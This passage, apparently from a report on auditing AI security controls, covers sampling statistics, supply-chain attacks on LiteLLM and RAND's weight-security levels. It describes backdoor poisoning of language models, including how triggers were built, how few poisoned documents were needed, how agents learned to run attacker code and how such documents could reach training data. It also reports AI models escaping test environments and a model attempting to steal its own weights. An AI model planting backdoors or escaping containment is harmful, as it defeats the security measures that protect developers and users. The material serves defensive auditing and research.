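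LiteLLM traced the breach to Trivy, a security scanner that it ran automatically while building its software, so the attackers did not need a false audit report to get in. Trivy's maintainer, Aqua Security, said that an attacker had used stolen credentials to publish malicious Trivy releases on 19 March. LiteLLM said three weaknesses widened the damage: several jobs shared one build environment, that environment held long-lived release credentials, and the build did not require a specific version of Trivy.

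### What lawsuits and investigations have found

As of early December 2026, no court or regulator appears to have ruled on the allegations against Delve. The lawsuits so far mostly concern a data breach in March at Mercor, a company that recruits people to give feedback on AI models. Bloomberg Law's *AI Talent Recruiter Mercor Hit With Suit Over March Data Breach* describes a proposed federal class action accusing Mercor, Delve and LiteLLM of negligently failing to protect workers' and job seekers' personal information. Mercor faced at least seven class actions by 23 April, according to PYMNTS's *AI Startup Mercor Faces Lawsuit Over Data Breach* (2026), and strongly disputes the claims. These filings contain only the plaintiffs' allegations, so they don't yet add to the evidence about the audits.

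Other bodies reacted sooner. WeMoral's *Delve sold fake compliance then called the whistleblower a hacker* reports that the startup investor Y Combinator removed Delve from its directory in April. It also reports that the AICPA body overseeing peer reviews of accounting firms has asked its reviewers to watch for risk assessments and tests that do not vary between clients. WeMoral sells whistleblowing software and has an interest in the story. The instruction to reviewers would still make sense, because one of these reports looks normal on its own and the repetition shows only when someone compares several.

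*Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026) reports that investigators later linked the March attack to a hacking group called TeamPCP and that Australian police have charged two alleged members. The criminal case concerns the malware, and nothing made public so far establishes whether the evidence behind LiteLLM's own certificates was false.

### Why false evidence makes a certificate worthless

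A certificate is useful only if a company with broken controls is less likely to get one. Suppose a customer thinks there is a 60% chance that a supplier's access control works. If honest auditors pass 95% of working controls and 20% of broken ones, a pass raises the customer's estimate to about 88%. If the auditor passes everybody, the estimate stays at 60%, because a broken control is as likely to pass as a working one. DeepDelver recalls Delve saying, as reassurance, that it had never failed an audit, which should have worried a careful buyer.

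The supplier's controls may still be good even if its certificate is worthless, but the customer needs other evidence of that. IANS advises companies to choose five to ten controls at random and check that the evidence for each exists and is current. It also suggests getting written confirmation that the auditors designed and carried out their own tests. Mondaq's *The Delve Scandal* recommends asking whether the findings make sense, since "zero incidents" across hundreds of organisations should prompt questions.

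### What genuine evidence would have left open

Suppose instead that LiteLLM's auditors had tested every control in their scope and had genuine, complete evidence for all of them. A Type II report covers only the controls within its scope, over a period that has already ended. An accurate report could have shown no failures up to the end of February, and the malicious Trivy releases would still have appeared on 19 March.

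The attacker's route would have avoided some of the evidence. LiteLLM's early findings suggested that he had bypassed the official release process and uploaded the packages straight to PyPI. An assessor who treated the release system's log as the full population of releases could have found that every release in it followed the rules. She would have had to compare the log with PyPI's list to find the two bad versions, and by then people would have installed them.

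An honest audit might still have reduced the risk. A competent assessor who looked at the build system's settings could have seen and reported the long-lived release credentials and the scanner with no fixed version. She might not have looked there, though, because in a SOC 2 examination the company draws up the list of controls.

LiteLLM's check of its earlier releases is a good example of audit evidence. The company downloaded each published package, computed its hash, scanned it for traces of the malware and compared its contents with the corresponding version of the source code. It published the results with hash prefixes and source versions, so outsiders can repeat much of the comparison. The published list may be incomplete, though. LiteLLM says the check covered every release from 1.78.0 to 1.82.6 on both PyPI and Docker, another distribution channel, but the PyPI part begins at 1.81.3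 and has no entry for 1.81.4. There may be an innocent reason, such as a version number that the company never used. PyPI's release history would show whether the missing versions were released.

### The second attack on LiteLLM

LiteLLM tightened its release process after March. According to IT-Administrator's *LiteLLM*, a German trade report, releases then ran through a private repository, the company signed its Docker images, and only an account tied to one office laptop could publish. An assessor examining these controls in September might well have found them all in place. In the week of 19 October, however, the team temporarily widened release rights so that two engineers could deliver fixes to customers every day.

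On 21 October an attacker with the GitHub credentials of three LiteLLM engineers published another malicious version, 1.107.0. The security firm Wiz counted about 49,000 downloads. Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026) describes how he used one account to change the release pipeline and start the release, a second to approve it and a third to delete the workflow records. The approval record was therefore genuine, but the same attacker controlled both accounts. The signature did not expose the malware either, because, as LiteLLM acknowledged, its own pipeline had "built, signed and published" it.

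*The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Jensen and Wang, 2026) traces the three stolen credentials to a master key that somebody had put in a public repository in May. Martin reports that the company noticed at the time and removed the file but did not revoke the key. An assessor who asked for proof of the repair could have seen that the file was gone, but would have had to try the key to learn that it still worked.

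The deleted records left investigators with fewer logs. On the day of the attack, before it had the evidence, LiteLLM wrongly suspected that the intruder had used a recently patched software flaw. Two days later it published the account of the unrevoked key. It left its earlier updates online with a note that it had since found some of them inaccurate or incomplete.

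## How many items to check: sampling and its limits

To test change approval at the example company, the assessor checked all 1,240 changes from the first half of the year and found six that nobody had approved. Checking every record takes time, especially when a person must open and judge each one, so auditors often check a random sample instead. In auditing, the population is every occasion on which a control should have acted, and a deviation is an occasion on which it did not act as specified. A random sample of 25 changes would have had only about an 11% chance of including any of the six unapproved changes.

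### When every item passes

If a share p of the population is faulty, one randomly chosen item passes with probability 1 − p, and n items all pass with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. An assessor who finds no faults needs to know how easily that could happen by luck. She picks a tolerable rate, the highest share of faulty items she could accept, and makes the sample large enough that a control failing at that rate would rarely produce a sample with no faults.

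If the tolerable fault rate is 5% and she accepts a 5% chance of wrongly concluding that the rate is lower, she needs 0.95ⁿ to be at most 0.05. This gives n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.95 = 58.4, so she checks 59 items. If all 59 pass, she has 95% confidence that the fault rate is below 5%. For 90% confidence that the rate is below 10%, she needs ln 0.10 / ln 0.90 = 21.9, or 22 items.

| Tolerable rate | Clean items for 90% confidence | Clean items for 95% confidence |
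|---|---|---|
| 10% | 22 | 29 |
| 5% | 45 | 59 |
| 1% | 230 | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,302 | 2,995 |

Confidence here describes how reliably the test detects a control that fails too often. A control that fails 5% of the time would pass the 59-item test less than once in 20 attempts. Confidence is not the probability that this particular control is good, which also depends on what the assessor knew beforehand.

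The example company makes 2,400 code changes a year. Suppose an assessor checks 25 of them at random and finds two approvals for each. At 90% confidence, she can rule out only failure rates above 8.8%, the value of p that solves (1 − p)²⁵ = 0.10. As many as 211 changes a year, or about four a week, could still lack the two approvals, though there may be none.

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, uses the same arithmetic. Its *Financial Audit Manual* (2026) sets a sample of 45 for controls that operate more often than weekly, assuming 90% confidence, a 5% tolerable rate and no expected deviations. The manual uses 58 items at 95% confidence to test whether transactions complied with the law, one fewer than the formula gives (58 items with no deviations give 94.9%). This sample drops to 32 items, at 80% confidence, if the auditor has judged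 the related controls effective.

These sizes assume a population of more than 5,000. A smaller population needs a smaller sample, but GAO notes that the difference is minor unless the sample exceeds a tenth of the population. The 2,400 changes therefore need almost as large a sample as 2.4 million would.

Some controls operate too rarely for statistical sampling. For a weekly control, GAO's *Federal Information System Controls Audit Manual* (2026) suggests testing five to nine of the 52 occasions, and for a quarterly one, two of the four. GAO does not treat these as statistical samples and expects auditors to rely on other evidence. If the head of security had skipped five of the year's 52 weekly reviews, a random sample of nine weeks would miss all five skipped reviews 37% of the time.

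### What one deviation changes

If one of the 25 changes has no approval, the highest rate of unapproved changes that the assessor cannot rule out at 90% confidence rises from 8.8% to 14.7%, or about 350 changes in the year. The best single estimate is 1 in 25, or 4%, which would be 96 changes. In a sample of 59, one deviation lowers her confidence that the rate is below 5% from 95% to 80%. To tolerate one deviation and still have 95% confidence, she would have had to plan a sample of 93.

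Under GAO's financial manual, an auditor working at 90% confidence and a 5% tolerable deviation rate may accept no deviations in 45 items, one in 78, or two in 105. One deviation in 45 fits a tolerable rate of 10%, so it can still support a weaker conclusion about a financial control. With two deviations in 45, the auditor has to conclude that the control is not operating effectively.

Checking more items after finding a deviation can make a faulty control more likely to pass, because it gets a second chance. Suppose an assessor finds one deviation in 45 items, adds 33 to reach 78, and passes the control if the extra items are clean. A control that fails 5% of the time then has about a 14% chance of passing, compared with 10% under the original plan. GAO tells auditors to consult a sampling specialist before enlarging a failed sample, and not to use the standard tables to evaluate the larger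 one.

The cause of a deviation often matters more than the number of deviations. If the unapproved change went in while an administrator had suspended the rule, the auditor should look at every suspension in the year, because she will learn more from those than from another 33 random changes. GAO also counts an item as a deviation if the auditor cannot test it, for instance because the company has lost the record, and no other procedure can show whether the control was applied.

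### How many faults are tolerable

A tolerable rate of 5% comes from financial auditing, where a few unapproved invoices may not distort the accounts. GAO generally accepts 90% confidence in tests of controls because auditors usually get further evidence, such as by checking the balances. An assessor of access to model weights has no equivalent check, because copying a file leaves the original in place.

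At the example company, 5% would mean 120 unapproved changes to training code, and one could be enough to plant a backdoor. The required sample grows as the tolerable rate falls, and ruling out a rate of 1% takes 299 clean items. If a single unapproved change is hidden among the 2,400, the chance of finding it equals the fraction she checks. She would have to check 2,280 changes for a 95% chance of finding it, so she might as well check them all.

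### What the formula assumes

The formula works only if the assessor chooses the sample at random. GAO permits simple random selection, in which every possible sample is equally likely, and systematic selection, which starts at a random point and takes items at a fixed interval, here about every 40th change. A sample chosen by the company's engineers doesn't qualify, even if they mean well, because they tend to pick changes with tidy records.

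The population also has to be complete. Even a very large sample from LiteLLM's official release log would apparently have missed March's malicious versions.

One sample can cover several teams only if they follow the same process. If 60 of the 2,400 changes belong to a small repository whose administrator never switched on the approval rule, a random sample of 59 would miss all 60 about 22% of the time. GAO advises auditors to consider separate samples where local managers can change a control. In this example, checking a handful of changes from each repository would expose the problem.

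Finally, the assessor has to recognise a fault when she sees it. If she spots only half of the faulty items she examines, a true fault rate of 5% looks like 2.5%, and she needs 119 clean items instead of 59. If she cannot recognise the fault at all, she will not find it with a sample of any size.

Honest mistakes tend to fit these assumptions, since a tired engineer who skips a step will probably skip it again and leave an obvious gap in the records. An attacker, however, needs to succeed only once, and if he makes one malicious change among 2,400, a sample of 59 has a 2.5% chance of including it. He may also bypass the recorded process or make the change look legitimate, as LiteLLM's attacker did in October by approving his own change from a second stolen account.

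According to the PCAOB's *AS 2201*, the standard on auditing financial controls, controls are usually more likely to fail against fraud than against error.

### One test, or every item

Software applies the same rule to every case, so an assessor can learn a good deal from testing an automated control once. If the example company's code server refuses a change that has only one approval today, it should refuse the next such change too, as long as the rule and its settings stay the same. GAO accepts observing one or a few instances of a control built into software, but it bases the conclusion partly on the controls around the software, such as limits on who can change its settings.

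The company's administrators can suspend the rule, so a successful test in July gives little evidence about March unless she can show that nobody altered the rule in between. She also needs to test each distinct case the rule has to handle, since a server that refuses a change with one approval might still accept an edit made after the second approval.

An auditor can sometimes carry a result over from year to year if the control has not changed. Protiviti (2022), a consultancy, quotes a provision of AS 2201 under which an auditor may conclude that an automated control is still effective without repeating the previous year's specific tests. Protiviti describes three years as a generally appropriate interval between full tests, with a new test after any significant change in configuration. Three years would be far too long for a research cluster whose settings change every week.

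If both the activity and the approvals exist as data, a script can check every item. In minutes, it could match each of the 2,400 changes to two approvals of the exact version. This would remove the risk that an unlucky sample misleads the assessor, but not other errors. A script that counts an author's approval of her own change would repeat that error across all 2,400, so GAO requires a technical review of whether the tool's results are complete and accurate. Planting a few faults is another way to test the script.

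A script cannot check whether approvers read the changes they approved. To find out, the assessor could pick 59 approved changes at random and ask an independent engineer to review them again. Sampling works well here because careless reviewing is usually a habit and a second reviewer can often recognise it.

### The 250-document study

Training data is the worst case for sampling because the dataset is enormous and an attacker may need to alter very little of it. In October 2025, Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute published evidence against researchers' earlier assumption that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the data. Under that assumption, large models would be protected by the size of their datasets.

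Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained language models from scratch in four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (individual weights). They trained every size on about 20 tokens (pieces of text) per parameter, a standard ratio, which came to 260 billion tokens for the largest. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double the standard amount. In each case, they scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the data. With three random seeds for each of the 24 combinations, this came to 72 models.

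Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and then several hundred random tokens. The aim was to create a backdoor that made the model produce gibberish whenever its input contained the phrase. The researchers gave each model 300 text excerpts with and without the trigger and compared the perplexity (unpredictability) of its continuations. They counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50.

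The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but succeeded with 250 at every model size, raising perplexity by more than 200 by the end of training. Those 250 documents held about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of the training data for the largest model and 0.0035% for the smallest. The largest model had trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this made no noticeable difference to the attack's success.

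The same pattern held when the researchers fine-tuned existing models, that is, trained them further on a smaller dataset. Using Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, they varied the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 and found that the attack's success still depended mainly on the number of poisoned ones. *SilentCall* (2026), a later paper on agents that call software tools, reports a similar pattern in 161 fine-tuning runs on a 4-billion-parameter model, where the number of poisoned examples mattered but their share did not. Near the threshold, the random seed determined whether the backdoor took hold.

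Producing gibberish is a simple and fairly harmless behaviour, and Anthropic wrote that it was unclear whether the pattern would hold for larger models or more harmful behaviours. Souly and colleagues found that further training on clean data slowly weakened a related backdoor. In a smaller test, their backdoors did not survive post-training, the later stages that turn a raw model into an assistant. The figure of 250 therefore comes from one easy attack and is not reliable as a safe limit or a universal recipe.

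Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) later tested a harder attack in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They added documents to the pretraining data that taught models to download and run an attacker's program on seeing a trigger, then put the models through clean post-training to make agents that operate a computer's command line. When 0.1% of the 100 billion training tokens came from poisoned documents and the trigger was a file path containing a particular company's name, the 4-billion-parameter agent issued the malicious command in at least one of 32 attempts on 92.7% of test prompts. With a rare string of characters as the trigger, it did so on 10.5%.

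With the poison cut to 2,500 documents that used the rare string, the agent still issued the command on 1.4% of prompts. The exact rate is uncertain because it comes from a single run. The result suggests that a reliable attack of this kind needs far more than 250 documents, though perhaps still few enough for a determined attacker to supply. Every model was trained on the same amount of text, so the experiment cannot show whether the number needed stays constant as datasets grow.

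An attacker also has to get documents into the dataset. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how often text posted as comments on other people's websites would get in, using simulated posts rather than live sites. About 3.4% of 181,857 crawled pages had comments, 71.9% of the comments survived text extraction, and 5.5% of those survived developers' filters for poor text. Together, these rates imply success on 0.13% of pages. To land 250 documents, an attacker would have to try roughly 190,000 pages, which automated posting could manage.

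The evidence on model size is mixed. Hu and colleagues found that their attack grew stronger as models increased from 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. Graf and colleagues planted a bias towards one company over a rival, and found that post-training removed more of the effect in larger models. The two studies tested different behaviours, mostly in models smaller than the leading commercial ones, so neither result settles what would happen at that size.

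### Searching 260 million documents

The largest models are trained on 260 billion tokens, which is 260 million documents at 1,000 tokens each. Suppose the example company has a dataset of that size and an attacker has planted 250 documents in it, about one in a million. If the reviewer samples 59 documents and finds none poisoned, they can be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of the dataset is poisoned, but 5% is 13 million documents.

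To have a 95% chance of drawing at least one of the 250 poisoned documents, she would need to sample about 3.1 million documents at random. At a minute each, that would take about 52,000 hours, or 29 years of full-time work for one person. If the poisoned documents share an odd phrase, finding one could let her search the whole dataset for that phrase. Otherwise she would have to keep reading. To cut the 250 down to 100, which was too few for the attack to work in the study, she would have to read about 60% of the dataset, or 156 million documents.

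She would also have to recognise a poisoned document when she read it. A page that turns into gibberish is easy to spot, but Hu and colleagues' most effective documents read like ordinary technical writing, such as a programmer's note about a routine repair. Software can miss poisoned text too. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) tested three anomaly detectors and a language model used as a judge on poisoned fine-tuning examples written to look normal. Most configurations caught none of the examples, and the best missed more than half.

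A machine filter can read every document, so its limit is accuracy rather than sample size. If a filter wrongly flags one clean document in 1,000, it will flag 260,000 of them alongside at most 250 poisoned ones, and somebody will have to sort them or throw them all away. A filter that catches 99.9% of poison forces the attacker to plant 1,000 times as much. According to a calculation in *AI Integrity* (2026), a report on protecting models from sabotage, that would still be only 0.00029% of a dataset of 100 trillion tokens.

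### Which controls suit sampling

Two of the example company's five controls need little sampling. The company released 14 models last year, so an assessor can check every signature. A script can compare every read of the weights files with the list of permitted accounts, so a sample would only add uncertainty.

Test-environment isolation has no natural list of items to sample. An assessor tests it by trying to get out of the environment, and she or a script has to repeat the attempt because the connections can change from day to day.

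A script can check that change approvals exist, but a random sample is the best way to judge how well people reviewed the changes. Sampling is also the best way to check the written reasons for emergency changes if there are too many to read.

In dataset approval, sampling can find common defects. If 1% of the documents contain private phone numbers, 299 random documents will very probably include at least one. For deliberate poisoning, the company has to check where each document came from, who could have altered it, and whether it has changed since the reviewer approved it. A machine can make many of these checks for every document, provided somebody recorded the necessary information at the time.

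A document from a reputable source can still be harmful. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of the tokens in Wikipedia, and the comments that Graf and colleagues studied would appear on other people's legitimate websites. Hu and colleagues suggest preferring trusted sources and giving anonymous web text less weight. If someone finds a poisoned document, the company can also use a record of its source to identify which others to pull out and examine.

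## Testing a control by trying to make it fail

In a refusal test, an assessor submits something that the control must reject and checks whether it does. She needs this test when the records contain no refusals, for instance because nobody submitted an unsigned model to the example company last year.

Trying to make a control fail differs from re-performance, in which a tester repeats the control's work on a real case and compares the results. For example, she might verify the signatures on last year's 14 models again. Re-performance disturbs nothing, but it covers only cases the control has already handled.

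A planted fault is a harmless violation that a tester deliberately introduces to find out whether anyone notices. For example, she might create a dummy account that nobody can log in to, give it permission to read the model weights, and wait for the weekly permission review to find it. The time taken is part of the result, because a review that takes six weeks to find the account would be too late to stop a thief.

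In a red-team exercise, skilled people pursue a goal, such as getting a copy of a weights file, by any route the rules permit. They may never touch the control the company wants to test. If a backup server holds a second, poorly guarded copy of the weights, the team can take that copy even if the access limits on the first one pass every refusal test.

### A safe test for each control

An assessor has to plan for the control to fail, so each test below stays harmless even if it does.

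| Control | Test | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset approval | Add the hash of a small, plain text file to the company's list of known malicious files, then submit the file as a new dataset. | The intake system quarantines the file and alerts the reviewer, and no training job can load it. |
| Change approval | Submit a change that only adds a comment to a training script, get no approvals, and try to launch a tiny job from it. | The code server refuses the change and the cluster refuses the job. |
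| Model signing | Offer an unsigned checkpoint of a toy model with random weights for release to a private test channel. | The release system rejects it and logs the missing signature as the reason. |
| Weight access limits | Ask to read a dummy file, stored under the same permissions as the real weights, from an account that is not on the list. | The storage system denies the request, logs it and raises an alert. |
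| Test-environment isolation | From inside the environment, try to connect to an internet server that the company owns. | The connection fails, the server receives nothing, and the attempt appears in the traffic log. |

An attempt can fail for reasons unrelated to the control being tested. The release system might reject the toy model because its file name is too long, or the connection to the outside server might fail because the server is switched off. The assessor therefore repeats each test under conditions the control should allow. The same toy model should go through once it is signed, and the same connection should work from an ordinary office machine.

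One attempt also tests only one route. Models at both OpenAI and Anthropic have reached the internet from test environments, so she should try every service the machines can use, including the internal store they fetch software from.

Microsoft's guidance on assessing the security of AI systems calls for companies to verify datasets by cryptographic hash before use. An assessor can test this control by changing one character in a copy of an approved dataset and having a small job try to load it. The guidance also recommends withdrawing any model trained on untracked data until someone matches it to a recorded dataset. For this control, the assessor does better to plant a fault and wait, registering a toy model with no data record and counting the days until somebody asks about it.

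### Precautions in live training systems

A copy of the system is the safest place to test, but its settings may differ from those of the real system, which the claim is about. A large training run can occupy a cluster for weeks, so a careless test on the real system could do the company far more harm than the fault it was meant to find.

The assessor needs written permission that names the systems, the dates and a person who can stop the test at any moment. She should never use real weights, because if the access limits fail she will have a copy of what they protect. Any test that could slow the cluster should wait until the run has saved a checkpoint. Tests of data controls need particular care, because the model could be trained on a planted document that reaches a real run. She gives each document a unique marker, submits it at a stage before jobs load data, and searches the run's input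 for the marker afterwards.

Staff being tested should not know when the test will take place, but the head of security should have a list of every planted item. Anyone who responds to an alert can then find out with one phone call whether it is part of the test. Without the list, staff may spend a night investigating a dummy file, or dismiss a real intrusion as part of the exercise. Afterwards, the assessor removes each item and checks it off the list.

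If a control fails, she stops and reports it at once, because a real attacker could use the same weakness that afternoon.

### Reading the results

If the assessor plants 30 faults and the company catches them all, the miss rate could still be as high as 9.5% at 95% confidence. The formula is the same as for a clean sample (0.905³⁰ is about 0.05). If the company catches 29, the limit rises to 14.9%.

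Even the 9.5% limit holds only if the 30 faults resemble the ones the company is worried about. If she planted ten odd documents, ten altered settings and ten extra accounts, each kind had only ten trials, and the limit for each is 25.9%. Planting 30 copies of one file tests a scanner with fixed rules only once. The exercise gives no limit for kinds of fault that nobody thought to plant, which is a serious weakness because the people who invent the faults often know what the control looks for.

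Planted faults also measure only how often a detector misses a fault. A detector that raised an alarm on every file would catch all 30 faults and be useless, so the assessor has to count its alarms on harmless files too.

### Scanners for malicious model files

Some model file formats can contain code that runs as soon as someone loads the file, so companies scan the models they download. Ali and Case (2026), in *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do*, compared seven tools on 84 files labelled malicious and 252 harmless ones. They then checked 145,000 models that users had uploaded to three public platforms between 25 March and 5 May 2026. Their own tool, ModelShield, runs each model and monitors what it does. It found 41 malicious models, and they measured how many of those the other scanners caught.

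| Tool | Caught, of 84 malicious files | False alarms, of 252 harmless files | Caught, of the 41 found on public platforms |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | 75 (89%) | 16 (6%) | 29% |
| PickleScan | 79 (94%) | 16 (6%) | 56% |
| ModelAudit | 82 (98%) | 91 (36%) | 93% |
| Fickling | 2 (2%) | 252 (100%) | 80% |
| PickleBall | 84 (100%) | 51 (20%) | Not reported |
| DynaHug | 84 (100%) | 252 (100%) | Could analyse only 12% |
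| ModelShield | 47 (56%) | 0 | Defines the 41 |

DynaHug caught every malicious file by flagging everything, which makes it useless as a detector. One of the 84 files turned out to contain no malicious code, so a perfect scanner would have flagged 83 of them.

ModelScan's drop from 89% to 29% shows that a detection rate measured on one set of files is a poor guide to performance on others. Fickling's rate rose instead, because it could not read many of the benchmark's files. The last column is biased toward ModelShield, because the 41 models exclude any malicious model it missed.

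Of the 37 files ModelShield missed, 23 ran without doing anything harmful, and 16 of those only printed text. A tool that looks for harmful behaviour is right to ignore such files, but it will also ignore an assessor's harmless test file. The assessor can instead ask the supplier for a test file that the tool should recognise, or have a specialist imitate the harmful behaviour on a sealed machine with nothing valuable on it.

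As with filters for training data, false alarms outnumber correct ones when bad files are rare. In the benchmark, a quarter of the files were malicious, and 75 of ModelScan's 91 alarms were correct. On the platforms, only about one model in 3,500 was malicious. At ModelScan's benchmark false-alarm rate of 6.3%, scanning the 145,000 models would produce about 9,200 false alarms, though the rate there may differ. ModelShield raised no false alarms on 252 harmless files, which is encouraging, but its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 1.2% at 95% confidence.

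*DITTO* (2026) reports a scanner that caught all 92 malicious models in a benchmark assembled by its developers. The benchmark also held 959 harmless models. For files like those 92, the miss rate could be up to 3.2%. The developers ran the scanner three times with the same result, but the repeat runs tested no new files. They also included attacks they had discovered themselves, which any scanner they built should catch.

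A scanner may also fail to examine a file. According to *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (2025), Hugging Face labelled malicious test models "Safe" when none of its scanners supported their format. Harmless models of another kind were labelled "Unsafe". An assessor should therefore submit a harmless file in a format the scanner cannot read and check that the result is "not scanned".

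### RAND's five security levels

Testers can evaluate a scanner by counting files, but it is much harder to test a company's claim that it could keep its weights from organised criminals or a foreign intelligence service. Such claims often refer to the security levels (SLs) proposed in *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024). The study sorted attackers into five classes and defined a level for each, with a benchmark list of protective measures.

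| Level | Attackers to stop | Resources for one operation | Testing that the benchmark adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person with limited expertise, several days, up to $1,000 | Internal reviews |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | External reviews and rewards for reporting flaws |
| SL3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Ten experienced people, several months, up to $1 million, or an employee with access | Continuous penetration tests and an elite outside red team that sees the design and code |
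| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state agencies | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million, plus state resources | Attempts to take the weights out, by hand and automatically, and red-teaming of physical security |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people, years, up to $1 billion, plus state resources | An active search for unknown flaws |

The levels are cumulative, and the benchmarks also require two independent layers of security at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. At the first four levels, a system can "likely thwart" the attackers. At SL5, it "could plausibly be claimed" to thwart most of them, and RAND considered SL5 out of reach in 2024.

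"Likely" covers a wide range of probabilities. A system with a 90% chance of stopping each operation has a 65% chance of losing its weights if ten separate operations target it. RAND estimated that the leading states can each mount more than 100 SL4-type operations a year, though not all against the same company.

The estimates behind the levels came from expert judgement. For example, RAND (2024) said in announcing the study that an amateur might have less than a 20% chance of finding and exploiting an existing flaw in machine learning software, while the strongest state might have more than an 80% chance. Such figures are rounded averages of opinion about an ordinary technology company with basic security. The experts mostly agreed about SL1 and SL2. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against the strongest attackers, while others thought no system could seriously hinder them.

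### How others have used and revised the levels

RAND adapted the 262 controls it published for SL3 in August 2026 from NIST's SP 800-53 catalogue, so an assessor can break them into statements and test each one by NIST's method. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) renamed the original scale "weight security levels" and added a parallel scale for algorithmic insights. A company might reasonably want level 4 for its weights and level 2 for its insights, so "SL4" is now ambiguous unless the scale is named.

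The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit, wants developers to be able to reach SL5, the top of the scale, by 2028 or 2029. In March it published its first draft requirements, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), again as additions to SP 800-53. They concentrate on things that take years to arrange, such as buildings and specialised hardware. Systems that can read the weights would sit in isolated enclaves that run only signed, tested code. The draft counts a model that tries to steal its own weights as a kind of insider, but does not yet include measures specific to that threat.

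It also leaves open whether private companies can vet their staff well enough. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, argues that SL5 needs measures far beyond what private companies can provide, including facilities at secure locations and government authority. If that is right, a company could not reach SL5 by itself, however well it tested its controls.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) recommends security "roughly in line with RAND SL4" across the industry once models can replace the company's research staff or the scarce experts needed to create new biological or chemical weapons. Anthropic does not commit to following this recommendation unilaterally. In early December, Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers* carried a Reuters summary of a Financial Times report that placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3. The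 report relied on two unnamed people, and Reuters could not verify it.

Even the full assessments might not settle whether a system meets a given level. RAND called judging which real systems meet the levels "a challenging and even controversial task" and said that its benchmarks were neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime. A company that says "we are at SL3" may mean that it has put the listed measures in place, which an assessor can check. It may also mean that it would stop a ten-person criminal group, and the usual evidence for that is a red-team exercise.

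### When a red team fails

Suppose the example company hires four experienced testers for six weeks and asks them to copy a weights file. They fail, and the company announces that its weights are safe. Spelled out, its argument has five premises:

1. The team made a serious attempt and did not get the weights.
2. The team had at least the skill, time and money of the attackers whom the company fears.
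3. The rules allowed every route that those attackers would use.
4. If a route had existed, such a team would have found it.
5. The systems have not changed since.

The exercise supports only the first premise, and that premise still needs checking. If the defenders knew the dates and doubled the night shift, the team faced better security than a thief would.

The second premise fails on time alone for any attacker above an amateur or a lone professional. Four testers working for six weeks put in 24 person-weeks. An SL3 attacker with ten people for six months has 260, and an SL4 attacker with 100 people for a year has 5,200, more than 200 times the testers' total. The strongest states may also know of flaws that no commercial tester has heard of.

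The third premise fails because a lawful exercise can't use every method open to an attacker. RAND lists 38 ways to steal model weights, in nine categories, including bribery, extortion, planting a job candidate and armed break-in. A contract may also put suppliers off limits, which would have ruled out testing the route LiteLLM's attackers took in March, through a security scanner. RAND warns that extra protection in one category does not make up for a gap in another.

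The fourth premise wrongly treats one failed attempt as proof that success was impossible. By the formula for planted faults, at 95% confidence, one failed attempt rules out only success rates above 95%. Failures by three independent teams of the same quality would lower that limit to 63%. A company could hardly hire enough teams to establish safety by counting failures.

As for the fifth, LiteLLM's temporary widening of release rights in October shows how quickly a tested arrangement can change.

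A failed attack still gives a rough lower bound on the effort an attacker would need. If four good testers could not get the weights in 24 person-weeks, similar people using the same routes will probably need longer, and a thief who spends only a weekend is unlikely to succeed. But a second team might try something on its first day that the first team never thought of. The bound is also lower if attackers use AI models that find flaws faster than people do.

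RAND raises a stronger objection to measuring security by cost. A state that has already built reusable tools spends far less on one more operation than a newcomer would. An agency that already knows of the necessary flaw may need only an afternoon to do what takes a commercial team six weeks.

A company can partly address this by giving the testers an engineer's account, the source code and a design document at the start, so that the exercise no longer depends on how hard it was to get in. The SL3 benchmark specifies this kind of access. The testers' notes on where each attempt stopped, and which control stopped it, are then more useful than the fact that they failed.

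Some limits hold regardless of the attacker's skill. The SL5 draft proposes a physical cap on how fast data can leave a weights enclave. Over a link that carries one megabit per second, a two-terabyte file would take about 185 days to transfer, and an assessor can measure the link's speed. A thief could shorten the transfer by compressing the weights or stealing only part of them, or could carry out a disk instead. RAND's experts disagreed sharply about such caps, which some thought ineffective and too harmful to ordinary work.

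After the six-week test, the example company could defend a statement like this: "Between 1 June and 12 July, four testers with an engineer's account and our source code tried to copy a weights file. They reached the backup server but could not decrypt the copy stored there. We did not allow them to approach suppliers, bribe staff or enter employees' homes." The next team should start on the backup server.

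## Signed records of where data, code and models came from

To know which documents went into last spring's model, the example company needs records that its systems wrote at the time, because red teams and scanners can't determine this. A provenance record is a signed, machine-readable statement of how a dataset, program or model was made and what it was made from. It relies on cryptographic hashes and digital signatures.

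### What a hash and a signature show

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of fixed length. SHA-256, a common choice, produces 256 bits, usually displayed as 64 characters. The same content always gives the same hash, but changing one letter gives an unrelated result. For example, the SHA-256 hash of "hello" begins with 2cf24dba and that of "Hello" with 185f8db3. Cryptographers designed SHA-256 so that finding two different files with the same hash would take an impractical amount of computing.

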